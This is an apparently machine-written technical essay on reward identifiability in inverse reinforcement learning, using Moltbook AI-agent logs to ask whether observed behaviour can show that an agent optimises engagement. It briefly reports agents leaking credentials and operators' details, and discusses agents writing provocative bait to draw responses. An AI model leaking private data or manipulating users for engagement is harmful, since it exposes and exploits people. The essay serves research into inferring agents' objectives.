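# Can platform logs reveal whether AI agents optimise engagement? Reward identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning

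## What a platform log records and what it means to optimise engagement

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. Researchers have applied them to drivers choosing routes and to a manager deciding when to replace bus engines. AI agents on social platforms are a newer subject. The term here means programs built around a language model that post and reply without a person typing each message. These agents now run accounts alongside human users, and much of what they write is public.

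An outsider who follows an AI agent's account sees its posts, its replies and the responses it receives. Suppose the account asks many provocative questions and gets many answers. It may be pursuing engagement, meaning measurable responses such as replies, votes, shares or time spent. It may also be promoting a product, or following a plain instruction to ask questions, with the answers as a by-product. The account's aim affects how it behaves when users change. If they tire of provocation and start replying to careful summaries instead, an account that pursues replies should switch to summaries, while one that follows a fixed script will keep asking provocative questions.

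### What the log holds and what it leaves out

A platform log is a time-ordered record of what an account did and what response it received. Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a convenient example because several research groups have copied large parts of it. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) contains 78 days of activity, with 2,615,098 posts and 1,213,007 comments from 175,886 agents. It records each post's author, community, title, text, score, number of comments and time of creation. It also records each agent's name, self-description, reputation score (called karma), follower counts and owner's X handle, which is the most useful item for some purposes.

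The log does not record what an agent had read before it wrote, its system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives the model), which model is behind the account, or how a developer trained that model. It records vote totals but not who cast the votes.

Even the record of responses is incomplete. The archive keeps only the latest reading of each post, so the recorded score may differ from the score when the agent chose its next action. *MoltNet* (2026), a second dataset from the same site, does keep a vote history. Missing comments are a bigger problem. Of the 728,759 posts in the archive that report at least one comment, only 23.8% have any comment on file, which Gautam and colleagues attribute to a late start and to limits on how often they could query the site. *Form Without Function* (2026), whose crawler went back to 7,243 busy posts to fetch their full threads, retrieved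 6.7 million comments in 40 days, more than five times as many as the archive in about half the time. Treating the archive's comment table as complete would count many answered posts as ignored.

Gautam and colleagues describe Moltbook's authors as exclusively AI agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) more cautiously notes that the site does not verify that agents run its accounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether an autonomous agent, a human-directed agent or a person runs a given account. This caution seems right, because an owner's handle ties an account to somebody but does not show who wrote a particular post.

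Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, turn this into a formal argument. They give every post a hidden label, 0 if the agent wrote it on its own and 1 if a human directed it. The observer sees the text, the timing, the community, the votes and the replies. For any post that an agent produced on its own, an operator could have written a private instruction (a topic, a community's style, a rough time) that leads to exactly the same observables, so the observer cannot determine a post's label from that post alone. Zerhoudi and colleagues call this a conjecture. Even if a hidden instruction is always possible, it may be less likely than the agent having acted on its own. They allow for exceptions, such as a reply that follows an unforeseeable event faster than a person could type an instruction, which points towards autonomy. Agents also leak private details. A keyword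 search flagged 26.8% of posts for details such as credentials, locations or the operator's identity, though so simple a search probably flags some innocent posts.

Who directed a post is a separate question from what the account pursues, but much of the evidence on both is in the same unseen prompt. The platform's staff can see more, such as which threads the site sent to the account. Outsiders need a legal route to that data.

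### A posting account as a Markov decision process

Inferring an objective from behaviour requires a model of how objectives produce behaviour. The usual choice is the Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) sets it out for this purpose. A small invented example shows the parts of the model.

Suppose an account acts once an hour. Its *state* is its situation at that moment, which in this simplified example is either "quiet", when nobody has answered lately, or "busy", when a thread is active. It has two *actions*, a plain post and a provocative one. *Transition probabilities*, written P(s′|s,a), give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. For example, a provocative post in the quiet state might lead to the busy state with probability 0.6, and a plain post with probability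 0.2. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A real agent's state would have to include far more, such as the text of the thread, any stored memory and the prompt.

In the model, the *reward*, r(s,a), is the number attached to taking action a in state s, and the agent seeks a high total. The reward might be the expected number of replies for an account that pursues engagement, or the number of product mentions for one that sells something. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. With γ at 0.9, a reply due in an hour counts as 0.9 of a reply now, and a reply due in ten hours as about 0.35.

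A *policy*, π(a|s), is the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onwards. Reward and value together give the worth of a single action:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Suppose that in the quiet state a plain post earns two replies at once and a provocative one earns only one, but that the busy state is worth four replies more than the quiet one. The provocative post gives up one reply now. It also raises the chance of a busy thread by 0.4, which is worth 0.9 × 0.4 × 4 = 1.44. On balance it comes out 0.44 ahead, so an account that cared only about the next hour would post plainly and a more patient one would provoke.

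### From reward to behaviour and back

Ordinary reinforcement learning solves the forward problem: given the reward, find a good policy. A perfect maximiser would typically settle on one action per state and never vary it. Recorded behaviour hardly ever looks like that, so most work on the inverse problem assumes noisy optimality instead, in which better actions are more likely but none is certain. The standard form is the softmax policy:

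π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ),

with the sum over all available actions b. The number λ sets the amount of noise. In the example, λ = 1 makes the account provoke 61% of the time. At λ = 0.1 the figure is about 99%, and with a very large λ the account in effect tosses a coin. Cao and colleagues obtain this formula as an exact optimum by giving the agent a bonus, scaled by λ and counted in V, for keeping its choices random.

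Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that they assume a person always picks the best action but reacts to things the observer cannot see, so deterministic choices look random from outside. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption about the unseen influences and with matching scales, both explanations yield the same policy and the same distribution of records, so no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish them. Both have some plausibility for an AI account, since language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the log does not include the prompt and feed that steer them.

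The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the policy. In principle, the policy can be estimated by counting. Cao and colleagues compute how often the agent took action a when it was in state s, as a share of all its times in that state, and they estimate the transition probabilities in the same way. Both estimates converge on the true values if every state and action keeps recurring. On a platform, though, the analyst has to build the states from what the log contains. If the agent read a news story in half of its quiet hours and provoked only then, but the log didn't record the reading, the count would average over two situations that the agent treated differently.

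Kang's version of the data consists of states, actions and next states, with no rewards at all. A platform log may look richer, because it contains votes and replies. But these are responses, and whether they enter the agent's reward is the very thing in dispute. One can write the reward as

r(s,a) = w·E(s,a) + g(s,a),

where E is the engagement that an action can expect to draw and g covers everything else the agent may be after. The log helps to estimate E. Whether the account pursues engagement is then the question of whether the weight w is above zero, and the log has no entry for w.

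*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that any method for inferring a reward from a policy needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule that links reward to policy. Softmax is one such rule. A language model with a prompt may not choose its posts by weighing discounted total rewards, and a mismatch between the assumed rule and how the agent actually decides, called misspecification, can lead the method to infer the wrong reward.

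The problem dates back to at least 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who watches an optimal controller can recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost function it minimises. By the 1970s, as Cao and colleagues recount, economists were asking similar questions about utility. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. Rust used this simple case to test a method that tries candidate reward functions, solves the whole decision problem afresh for each, and keeps the one that makes the recorded choices most probable.

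In machine learning, Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. In 2000, he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which presented three algorithms, including one for the realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. It also identified the main obstacle, which is that a large set of reward functions fits the same observed policy. Rawat and Rust believe the largest published application is one that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on those preferences improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The approach suits roads because a mapping company can measure distances, hills and traffic, whereas most of what an AI account reacts to is missing from the public log.

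### Three meanings of "optimises engagement"

So far, "pursues engagement" has meant that an agent's reward function gives engagement a positive weight. In ordinary use, saying that an AI agent optimises engagement can mean three different things, and any one of them can be true of an account without the other two.

(a) *The agent was trained on an engagement signal.* For example, a developer might have adjusted the model to more often produce the kind of draft that collected votes. This is a fact about how training set the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The evidence for it is in training records or in a comparison of the model before and after that training. Posts alone are weak evidence, because a model can also pick up an attention-getting style from ordinary training text, much of which people wrote to get attention.

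(b) *The agent is instructed to seek engagement.* The direct way to establish this is to read the prompt. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that platforms could partly resolve the question of who directs an agent by disclosing system prompts, and the same disclosure would help here. The agent's results are a poor substitute for the prompt, because an agent told to gain followers may be bad at it, and one told only to write jokes may gain thousands.

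(c) *The agent changes its behaviour to get more engagement.* This is a claim about what the account would do if the responses were different. To support it, an analyst needs responses that vary and a record of what the account did afterwards. Randomly varied responses are better evidence, because a big news event can change an agent's posts and its vote counts on the same day without either causing the other.

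Suppose a developer trains a model on votes and then freezes its weights. An operator connects it to a platform through software that passes on the text of threads but not the scores. The account then fits meaning (a) in full. It does not fit (c), because the model would write the same reply to the same thread if every upvote were a downvote, although votes might still influence which threads reach it.

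An account can still adapt when the model's weights are frozen. If the software feeds the model the scores of its earlier posts, the same weights can produce different posts after a success than after a failure. In the decision process, the scores are then part of the state, and the policy stays the same. An operator may also watch the votes and rewrite the prompt every evening. The account then adapts although the model does not, and the log shows only the combined result.

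An inferred reward alone does not distinguish these cases. While users' tastes stay the same, the frozen vote-trained model and an account that has adapted to those tastes may behave identically, and inverse reinforcement learning would then assign the same rewards to both. This matters because, as Cao and colleagues point out, a reward that only reproduces current behaviour may fail to predict what the agent does once its surroundings change.

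*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) measured how far Moltbook agents' later posts moved in the direction that votes and comments favoured, and compared the scores with a baseline from randomly permuted data. Agents that learned from feedback should have scored above the baseline, but the scores centred near zero and largely overlapped with it. This counts against meaning (c) for the content of posts, at least for most agents on that site. It does not bear on (a) or (b), and the paper attributes the agents' steady habits to the underlying model or the initial prompt. The measure also covers only meaning and wording, so it would miss an agent that kept its style but posted more often where votes came easily.

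## Proofs about a single log: many rewards fit the same behaviour

With an infinitely long log and a correct description of the account's states, an analyst could find the exact policy and transition probabilities by counting, but these would still not determine the reward. Several proofs establish this and measure how much about the reward remains undetermined.

In a small example, an account posts once an hour. Its state is "answered" if its last post got a response and "unanswered" otherwise. In either state, the account can write bait, which gets a response with probability 0.6, or a plain post, which gets one with probability 0.2. The discount factor is 0.9. The analyst sees a lot of bait and wants to know whether the account writes it to get responses.

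### Perfect maximisers

Constant bait in a log does not show that an agent's reward favours responses, although an agent with that reward will write only bait if it always takes the best action. Cao and colleagues point out that every action is optimal under a constant reward, so an agent with no preferences is consistent with any log. A reward of 1 for whatever the account does in each state, and 0 for everything else, fits just as well. The observer learns only that the recorded actions are among the best available, not that they are the only best ones.

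We also can't infer the strength of a preference from the log. Multiplying a reward by any positive number doesn't change the ranking of actions, so an agent that values a response at 0.001 and one that values it at 1,000 both write bait every hour.

To choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour, Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithms pick the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. This rule gives a single answer, but the agent's behaviour contains no evidence that its real reward satisfies it.

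### One reward for every value function

Noisy optimality looks more promising, because the action frequencies now carry information about the reward. Suppose the account writes bait 58.9% of the time in both states. This rules out a constant reward, under which it would write bait half the time. Under the softmax rule, the log-odds of two actions equal the difference between their Q values, divided by the noise level λ. If the analyst knows λ, the frequencies also distinguish a reward from its double.

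The ambiguity shrinks but does not vanish. Cao and colleagues prove exactly what is left. Fix the transition probabilities, γ, λ and a policy π that gives every action some chance. Then choose any function v that attaches a number to each state. There is exactly one reward under which the agent follows π and has v as its value function:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s).

The choice of v is completely free, and each choice gives a reward that fits the log perfectly.

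Half of the proof just rearranges an equation that the softmax policy satisfies, λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q and solving for the reward gives the formula above, with V in place of v. So anyone who knew the agent's value function could calculate its reward.

The other half has to show that an arbitrary v really is the value function of the reward built from it. Let V be the true value function of that reward, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ be the gap between the two. In the softmax model V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Putting the constructed reward into this equation leaves

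exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ P(s′|s,a) g(s′)),

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. Look at the state where g is smallest. The right-hand side is an average of terms, and none of them can be less than exp(γ min g), so min g ≥ γ min g. Because γ is below 1, the smallest gap cannot be negative. The same reasoning at the state where g is largest gives max g ≤ γ max g, so the largest gap cannot be positive. The gap is therefore zero everywhere, V equals v, and the softmax rule returns the policy π.

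The failure occurs because a choice reflects Q, the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of what it leads to. The policy shows how these sums compare across actions, but not how each one divides into its two parts.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n free numbers, the values v(s), one for each state. With 3 states and 4 actions, as in a Twitter study discussed in a later section, there are 12 reward numbers, 9 independent policy numbers and 3 free numbers. Only two of those 3 matter, because raising v by the same amount in every state just adds a constant to the reward, which affects no decision.

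Recording more kinds of action does not identify the reward, because each new action adds one observed frequency per state but also one unknown reward. A realistic model of an AI account would have to describe the states more finely, which adds more numbers that the analyst can choose freely. The reward also remains unidentified when the agent plans towards a fixed end date, if the reward may change over time. Cao and colleagues show that the analyst can then choose a value for every state at every time step before the end and still find a reward that fits the behaviour.

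They also ran the inference on a computer, with 10 states, 5 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a randomly generated reward. By the count above, 10 of the 50 reward numbers should be free. The program received the exact policy and transition probabilities, so there was no sampling error. From six random starting points, it found rewards that reproduced the policy with errors of the order of one in ten thousand, but it did not recover the true reward.

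### Potential shaping

Research on reward design had already identified this family of interchangeable rewards. A designer may want to add hints to an agent's reward, such as a small bonus for getting closer to a goal, without changing what the agent finally learns to do. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which hints are safe. If each state s is given a number Φ(s), called a potential, then adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′ leaves the best policy unchanged.

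The best behaviour stays the best because the additions cancel over time. One step adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters, and the next step subtracts it again. Over an endless run, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent's actions can't change that state. Hints without this form can change which behaviour is best, and Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to them.

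Kang writes the family with the sign reversed, as r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′), which is equivalent because Φ can be any function. This form shows the link to the theorem, since the formula of Cao and colleagues is the reward λ log π(a|s) shaped with the potential v. In Kang's proof, shaping raises the Q value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and a softmax choice depends only on differences between the Q values of actions within a state.

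Ng and colleagues also proved that potential shaping and positive rescaling are the only kinds of reward change that preserve optimal policies in every decision process. But an analyst of one platform is studying one particular process, where other changes may also leave a perfect maximiser's behaviour the same. Suppose plain posts became worth five less to the account that always writes bait, but only after an unanswered post. It would go on writing bait, although no combination of rescaling and shaping produces that change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. A noisy agent given the same penalty would write bait more often after an unanswered post, and this would be visible in the log. Noise therefore reduces the ambiguity to potential shaping alone.

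Economists had this result well before the machine-learning papers. Kang reports that Magnac and Thesmar proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice, the economists' counterpart of the softmax model. Given the same transition probabilities and discount factor, two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ by a potential. Since the two models generate the same records, the 2021 theorem is in substance the same.

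*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result from small tables of states to very general state and action spaces, including infinite ones, for agents that plan over a fixed number of steps. The result therefore also covers such agents when they read free text. Rewards that yield the same behaviour still differ by a potential, but they may also differ in situations that never arise.

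Their paper also shows that, for rewards built as weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights falls quickly, in proportion to one over the number of recorded trajectories. But this error measure excludes any change in the reward that leaves behaviour the same. More data can therefore narrow the reward down only to the set of rewards that produce the same policy.

Researchers can still choose a single reward from the family of compatible ones. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) restate the full family and then use a least-squares criterion to select a "canonical representative". They do not present this as a way of finding the reward the agent really had. Such a convention is useful for comparing estimates across studies, but as evidence of whether an account pursues engagement, it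 would be only as good as the reasons for choosing it.

### Five agents that write the same posts

The account with 58.9% bait illustrates these theorems. Let λ be 1, and suppose first that the agent values a response at 1, so it receives a reward of 1 for each hour in the answered state and 0 for each hour in the unanswered state. The chances of the next response are the same from both states, so the answered state is worth 1 more than the unanswered state. Bait raises the chance of reaching the answered state by 0.4, and the gain is discounted by 0.9 because it comes one step later. The log-odds of bait are therefore 0.9 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.36, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.36)), or 58.9%.

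We can shape this reward, in Kang's form, with a potential of −1 on the answered state and 0 on the unanswered one. In the answered state, the potential cancels the original reward of 1, leaving 0.9 times the chance of a response, which is 0.54 for bait and 0.18 for a plain post. In the unanswered state, the original reward and the potential are both zero, so the shaped reward takes the same two values. An agent with this reward is indifferent to having been answered and prefers writing bait for its own sake. The two values differ by 0.36, so this agent also writes bait 58.9% of the time in both states.

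These two rewards are points on a line. Let w be the worth of a response and b the extra reward for writing bait, whether or not it gets a response. The log-odds of bait are then (0.4γw + b)/λ, and any values of w and b that make this equal 0.36 fit the log.

| What the agent is after | Worth of a response (w) | Extra reward for bait (b) | Discount factor (γ) | Noise (λ) | Share of bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
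| Responses | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 58.9% |
| Writing bait | 0 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 1 | 58.9% |
| Writing bait, while disliking responses | −1 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 1 | 58.9% |
| Responses, with less patience | 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 58.9% |
| Responses, with more noise | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 58.9% |

The agent that dislikes responses still writes bait because its enjoyment of writing it outweighs that dislike. Its reward also fits the log, so the log cannot show whether the weight on engagement is positive or negative, let alone how large it is.

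The impatient agent cares twice as much about a response and discounts it twice as heavily. The theorem took the discount factor γ as given, but an analyst working with real logs has to estimate or assume it. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, treat γ as known because estimating it from choices requires further assumptions or information. They also fix the noise level at 1, because a strong preference with a lot of noise produces the same choices as a weak preference with little noise, as with the noisier agent in the table. Neither value is easy to defend for an AI account. For example, it is not obvious what discount factor describes a language model that answers one thread at a time.

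The agent that likes writing bait poses a further difficulty, because its two rewards, 0.54 and 0.18, can be read in two ways. They are by construction 0.9 times the response rates of the two kinds of post, so they could represent a taste for bait, or engagement that the agent credits to itself when it posts, before anyone replies. In the earlier split of the reward into engagement, w·E(s,a), and everything else, g(s,a), the numbers could belong to either term. On a platform where bait always draws the same response, both readings describe the same reward function, so even a method that recovered the reward exactly would not separate them. The two readings give different rewards only if the response rates change.

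### What the log does settle

Van der Laan and colleagues prove that all rewards that fit a policy still imply the same difference in value to the agent between any two policies, provided that γ, λ and the transition probabilities stay fixed. Shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so it does not change the difference between any two.

In the example, all three agents gain a discounted total of 3.6 from always writing bait rather than never writing it. The agent that values a response at 1 gains 0.4 responses an hour from the next hour onwards, which is worth 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3.6. The agent with a taste for bait gains 0.36 an hour starting at once, which is worth 0.36 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3.6. The agent that dislikes responses loses 3.6 on them and gains 7.2 from the writing. An analyst who accepts the behavioural model and the discount factor can therefore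 say that the account does better by its own standard with bait, and by how much, but cannot tell from the log whether responses are the reason. If the discount factor is really 0.45, the gain is about 0.65 instead of 3.6.

The same proof shows that if the platform removed one of an account's options and changed nothing else, all the rewards that fit the log would imply the same new behaviour. They may imply different behaviour if the transition probabilities change.

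### Maximum-entropy methods and the short-sighted agent

In practice, most analysts run an algorithm that returns a single reward rather than working with the whole family. Many of these algorithms belong to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. This approach selects the most random behaviour that matches what the log shows, so that it assumes as little else as possible. A common version gives each whole trajectory a probability proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and the exponential of its total reward.

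Cao and colleagues compare this formula with the trajectories that a noisily optimal agent would produce. They conclude that the formula implicitly makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(r(s,a)), the exponential of its immediate reward, with no term for later rewards. In their theorem, this corresponds to setting λ to 1 and giving every state the same value. Many methods therefore implicitly treat the agent as short-sighted. The discrepancy disappears when each action has only one possible outcome, as in some planning problems, but on a social platform nobody knows in advance who will reply.

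Because v is free, the analyst can always set it to zero, which makes the reward the logarithm of the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this the "myopic reward". It fits every noisily optimal agent perfectly, even a patient one, so a good fit from this method is no sign that the agent is short-sighted.

For the bait log, the calculation gives a reward of log 0.589 = −0.53 for bait and log 0.411 = −0.89 for a plain post, in both states. The difference is 0.36, and being answered adds no reward. Up to a constant, this is the reward of the agent with a taste for bait. The method would return it for all five agents in the table, including the three that post to get responses.

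This is a serious defect for studying engagement, because responses come after the post that prompts them. In this model, an account that acts to get later responses values the answered state more than the unanswered one. A method that gives all states the same value excludes that motive whatever the data, so a result showing no interest in responses is not evidence that the account lacks it.

An analyst can just as easily make the opposite mistake. One who allows the reward to depend only on responses, and assumes γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, will infer that a response is worth 1 to every agent in the table, including the one that dislikes responses. Both analyses match the log exactly, and they differ only because the analysts made different assumptions.

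Later methods have the same problem in less obvious forms. Guided cost learning, a deep-learning method from 2016, starts from the trajectory formula. Cao and colleagues analyse a variant that lets the reward change over time. Its best-fitting reward is, up to a constant for each time step, Q minus V, the advantage of an action over the agent's general prospects in that state. This equals the true reward only if all states have the same value at any given time step. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell the agent's recorded steps from an imitator's, and derives a reward from the classifier's score. Kang shows that when training fully succeeds, the score is log π(a|s), which an analyst could estimate by counting the agent's actions in each state. The method's designers added a potential to the score to try to separate reward from value, but this works only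 under restrictive conditions on the reward and the environment.

The criticism does not apply to the whole family. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study a version called maximum causal entropy, which computes, for each candidate reward, the policy of an agent that takes the future fully into account. But they also prove that if the candidate rewards are the logarithms of a set of policies, the method is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood, which is plain imitation. Whether the inferred agent looks ahead therefore depends on which candidate rewards the analyst allowed. Readers of a study that infers an account's motives this way should check whether its model lets one state be worth more than another, and what besides the platform log determined the size of the difference.

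## Proofs about added data and assumptions: what narrows the reward down

A single log leaves the analyst free to choose a value v(s) for each state, and different choices give different rewards. Data on the account's behaviour under other conditions can remove that freedom, and so can an assumption about the reward. An assumption needs separate justification because it is not evidence about the account, so readers of a study that infers an account's motives need to know which of the two produced its conclusion.

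### One reward under two sets of conditions

Suppose two agents have the same reward and the same noise level λ, but their discount factors differ, or their actions have different consequences. They could also be one agent before and after a change. Each policy on its own fits a whole family of rewards. But the two formulas for the reward must agree for every state and action, and subtracting one from the other makes the reward drop out:

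λ log π₁(a|s) − λ log π₂(a|s) = γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) − v₁(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′) + v₂(s).

If the analyst knows λ and the discount factors, only the value functions v₁ and v₂ are unknown. With n states and k actions, that gives n × k equations in 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two sets of conditions differ enough, either only one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant that affects no decision, or no reward does. Finding that no reward fits can show that the model is wrong. A single log can't show this, because some reward fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

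Cao and colleagues' definition of "differ enough" is hard to check in practice. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent condition that a computer can verify. For each action, the test places the matrix I − γ₁P₁ beside I − γ₂P₂, where I is the identity matrix and P₁ and P₂ hold the transition probabilities for that action. It then stacks these blocks into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning 2n − 1 independent equations. The rank can never reach 2n, because no behaviour reveals the constant. The paper also extends the condition to three or more agents.

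### When bait stops drawing responses

The account in the earlier example writes bait 58.9% of the time, on a platform where bait gets a response with probability 0.6 and a plain post with probability 0.2. If users tire of bait and both kinds of post then get a response with probability 0.2, the stacked matrix has rank 3, which is the rank needed with two states.

As before, let w be the worth of a response and b the extra reward for writing bait. The log-odds of bait were (0.4γw + b)/λ. After the change bait no longer raises the chance of a response, so the first term vanishes and the log-odds become b/λ. Five agents that wrote the same posts now behave differently:

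| What the agent is after | Share of bait before | Share of bait after |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 58.9% | 50% |
| Writing bait | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Writing bait, while disliking responses | 58.9% | 67.3% |
| Responses, with less patience | 58.9% | 50% |
| Responses, with more noise | 58.9% | 50% |

An analyst who knows that γ is 0.9 and λ is 1 can calculate the whole reward. The new log-odds equal b, and the fall in the log-odds divided by 0.36 equals w. An analyst who doesn't know γ and λ can't distinguish the three agents that post for responses, but can still find the sign of w, the weight on engagement, because bait falls when w is positive and rises when it is negative.

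The change also separates two explanations for the agent's rewards of 0.54 for bait and 0.18 for a plain post. The agent may be rewarded for posting bait itself, or for the responses it expects. Skalse and Abate point out that averaging over outcomes always turns a reward for outcomes into a reward for actions, but that the two are equivalent only under one set of transition probabilities. At the new response rates, the expected responses are worth 0.18 for either kind of post, so an agent rewarded for responses would choose bait 50% of the time. If the agent is rewarded for posting bait itself, its rewards don't change and it still chooses bait 58.9% of the time.

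The analyst has to make the comparison within each state. A scripted account might write bait 80% of the time after an answered post and 40% of the time after an unanswered one, however likely users are to respond. Its overall share of bait could then fall from 57% on the old platform to 48% on the new one because more of its posts go unanswered. An analyst who compared only the overall shares would mistake the account for an agent that pursues responses.

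Comparing states also tests the model. In this example, any fixed reward makes the log-odds of bait shift by the same amount in both states. If an account gave up bait after unanswered posts but kept it after answered ones, no fixed reward would fit, and the analyst would have to doubt the softmax rule, the description of the states or the assumption that the reward stayed the same.

All of this requires an agent that notices the change. The theorem assumes each policy is noisily optimal for its own conditions, but an agent that still expects bait to work will keep writing it, and one whose software passes on neither replies nor scores may never learn that conditions have changed. A frozen model that a developer once trained for engagement would also stay at 58.9%. When the two policies are identical, the left side of the equation is zero, and in this example the solution gives every state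 the same value. The inferred reward is then λ log π(a|s) plus a constant, so it is highest for whatever the agent does most often. This reward correctly predicts the agent's behaviour while the model stays frozen, but it does not reveal that the model was trained for engagement.

The test therefore detects whether an account pursues engagement now, but not whether training for engagement shaped it. Unchanged behaviour is also weaker evidence than changed behaviour, because the account may be indifferent to responses, unaware of the change or slow to learn.

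The change must also be large enough. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of the result depends on how well conditioned the equations are, meaning how much they amplify small errors in the data. Suppose an analyst's estimate of a log-odds of bait is off by 0.02, or about half a percentage point in the share. The resulting error in w is about 0.06 if bait loses its whole advantage, but about 0.44 if bait's response rate falls only from 0.6 to 0.55. Rolland and colleagues add that the rank condition is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, and they derive a separate condition for cases where those probabilities are estimated.

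### What more agents and more patience cannot settle

An analyst can identify a reward on an unchanged platform by comparing agents that share it but differ in patience. When the discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.45, the agent that values a response at 1 writes bait 54.5% of the time, while the agent with a taste for bait stays at 58.9%. Rolland and colleagues show that this method works whenever the available actions lead to sufficiently different next states. But the analyst would need two AI accounts known to have the same objective and different discount factors, and a platform log doesn't record objectives or discount factors.

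Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, examine the case where the agents' discount factors are unknown. They find that if an analyst assumes the wrong factors, either no reward reproduces the agents' policies or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that reward may be false. In the bait example, suppose that two accounts value a response at 1 and place no value on writing bait itself, and that the patient one writes bait 58.9% of the time and the impatient one 54.5%. An analyst who mixes up which account is patient will find a reward that fits both policies perfectly, but in which a response is worth −1 and writing bait is worth 0.54, so the weight on engagement has the wrong sign. Yao and colleagues report more encouraging results with more than two agents, where only a small set of discount factors was compatible with any reward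 in their experiments.

Some ambiguity remains however many agents are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is not identifiable if the state includes an exogenous variable, one whose next value depends only on its present value. The hour of the day is an example on a platform. The agent can't influence the hour, so an extra reward for evenings changes none of its decisions, whatever the response rates or the discount factor. This ambiguity is harmless for the question of engagement because it hides only how much the agent likes evenings, not what it prefers to post then.

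### Environments that an experimenter chooses

Waiting for users' tastes to change is slow, and the change may be the wrong one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead let an experimenter choose the conditions, as when a psychologist rearranges a mouse's maze or a marketer studies visitors to a website. They assume that the agent maximises its reward perfectly and that the reward depends only on the agent's state. In each experiment, the experimenter sets the transition probabilities, observes the optimal policy, and discards every reward under which another policy would have done better. After several experiments, the remaining candidates are the rewards under which every observed policy was optimal.

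Amin and Singh distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Experimental unidentifiability means that the experiments so far cannot distinguish two different sets of preferences. If the experimenter can impose any transition probabilities, a small (logarithmic) number of well-chosen experiments removes it. Representational unidentifiability always remains. It covers the units and zero point of the reward, as well as the constant reward, which gives an agent no preferences. Such an agent may behave in every experiment exactly as an engagement-seeker would, so Amin and Singh do not require an algorithm to recognise it.

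They also consider the more realistic case where the experimenter can only choose from a fixed list of environments. Choosing the environment that is expected to give the most information at each step is then close to the best possible plan, up to logarithmic factors. Most outsiders have less control than even this. A platform's staff could change the responses an account sees, but an outside analyst has to persuade users or wait. Field experiments that change feedback are therefore valuable.

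### Assumptions that select one reward

Without such data, many analysts make the reward unique by convention, commonly by setting the reward of one action to zero in every state. In the bait log, this convention determines whether the analyst concludes that the agent optimises engagement, even though it looks like a harmless choice of zero point.

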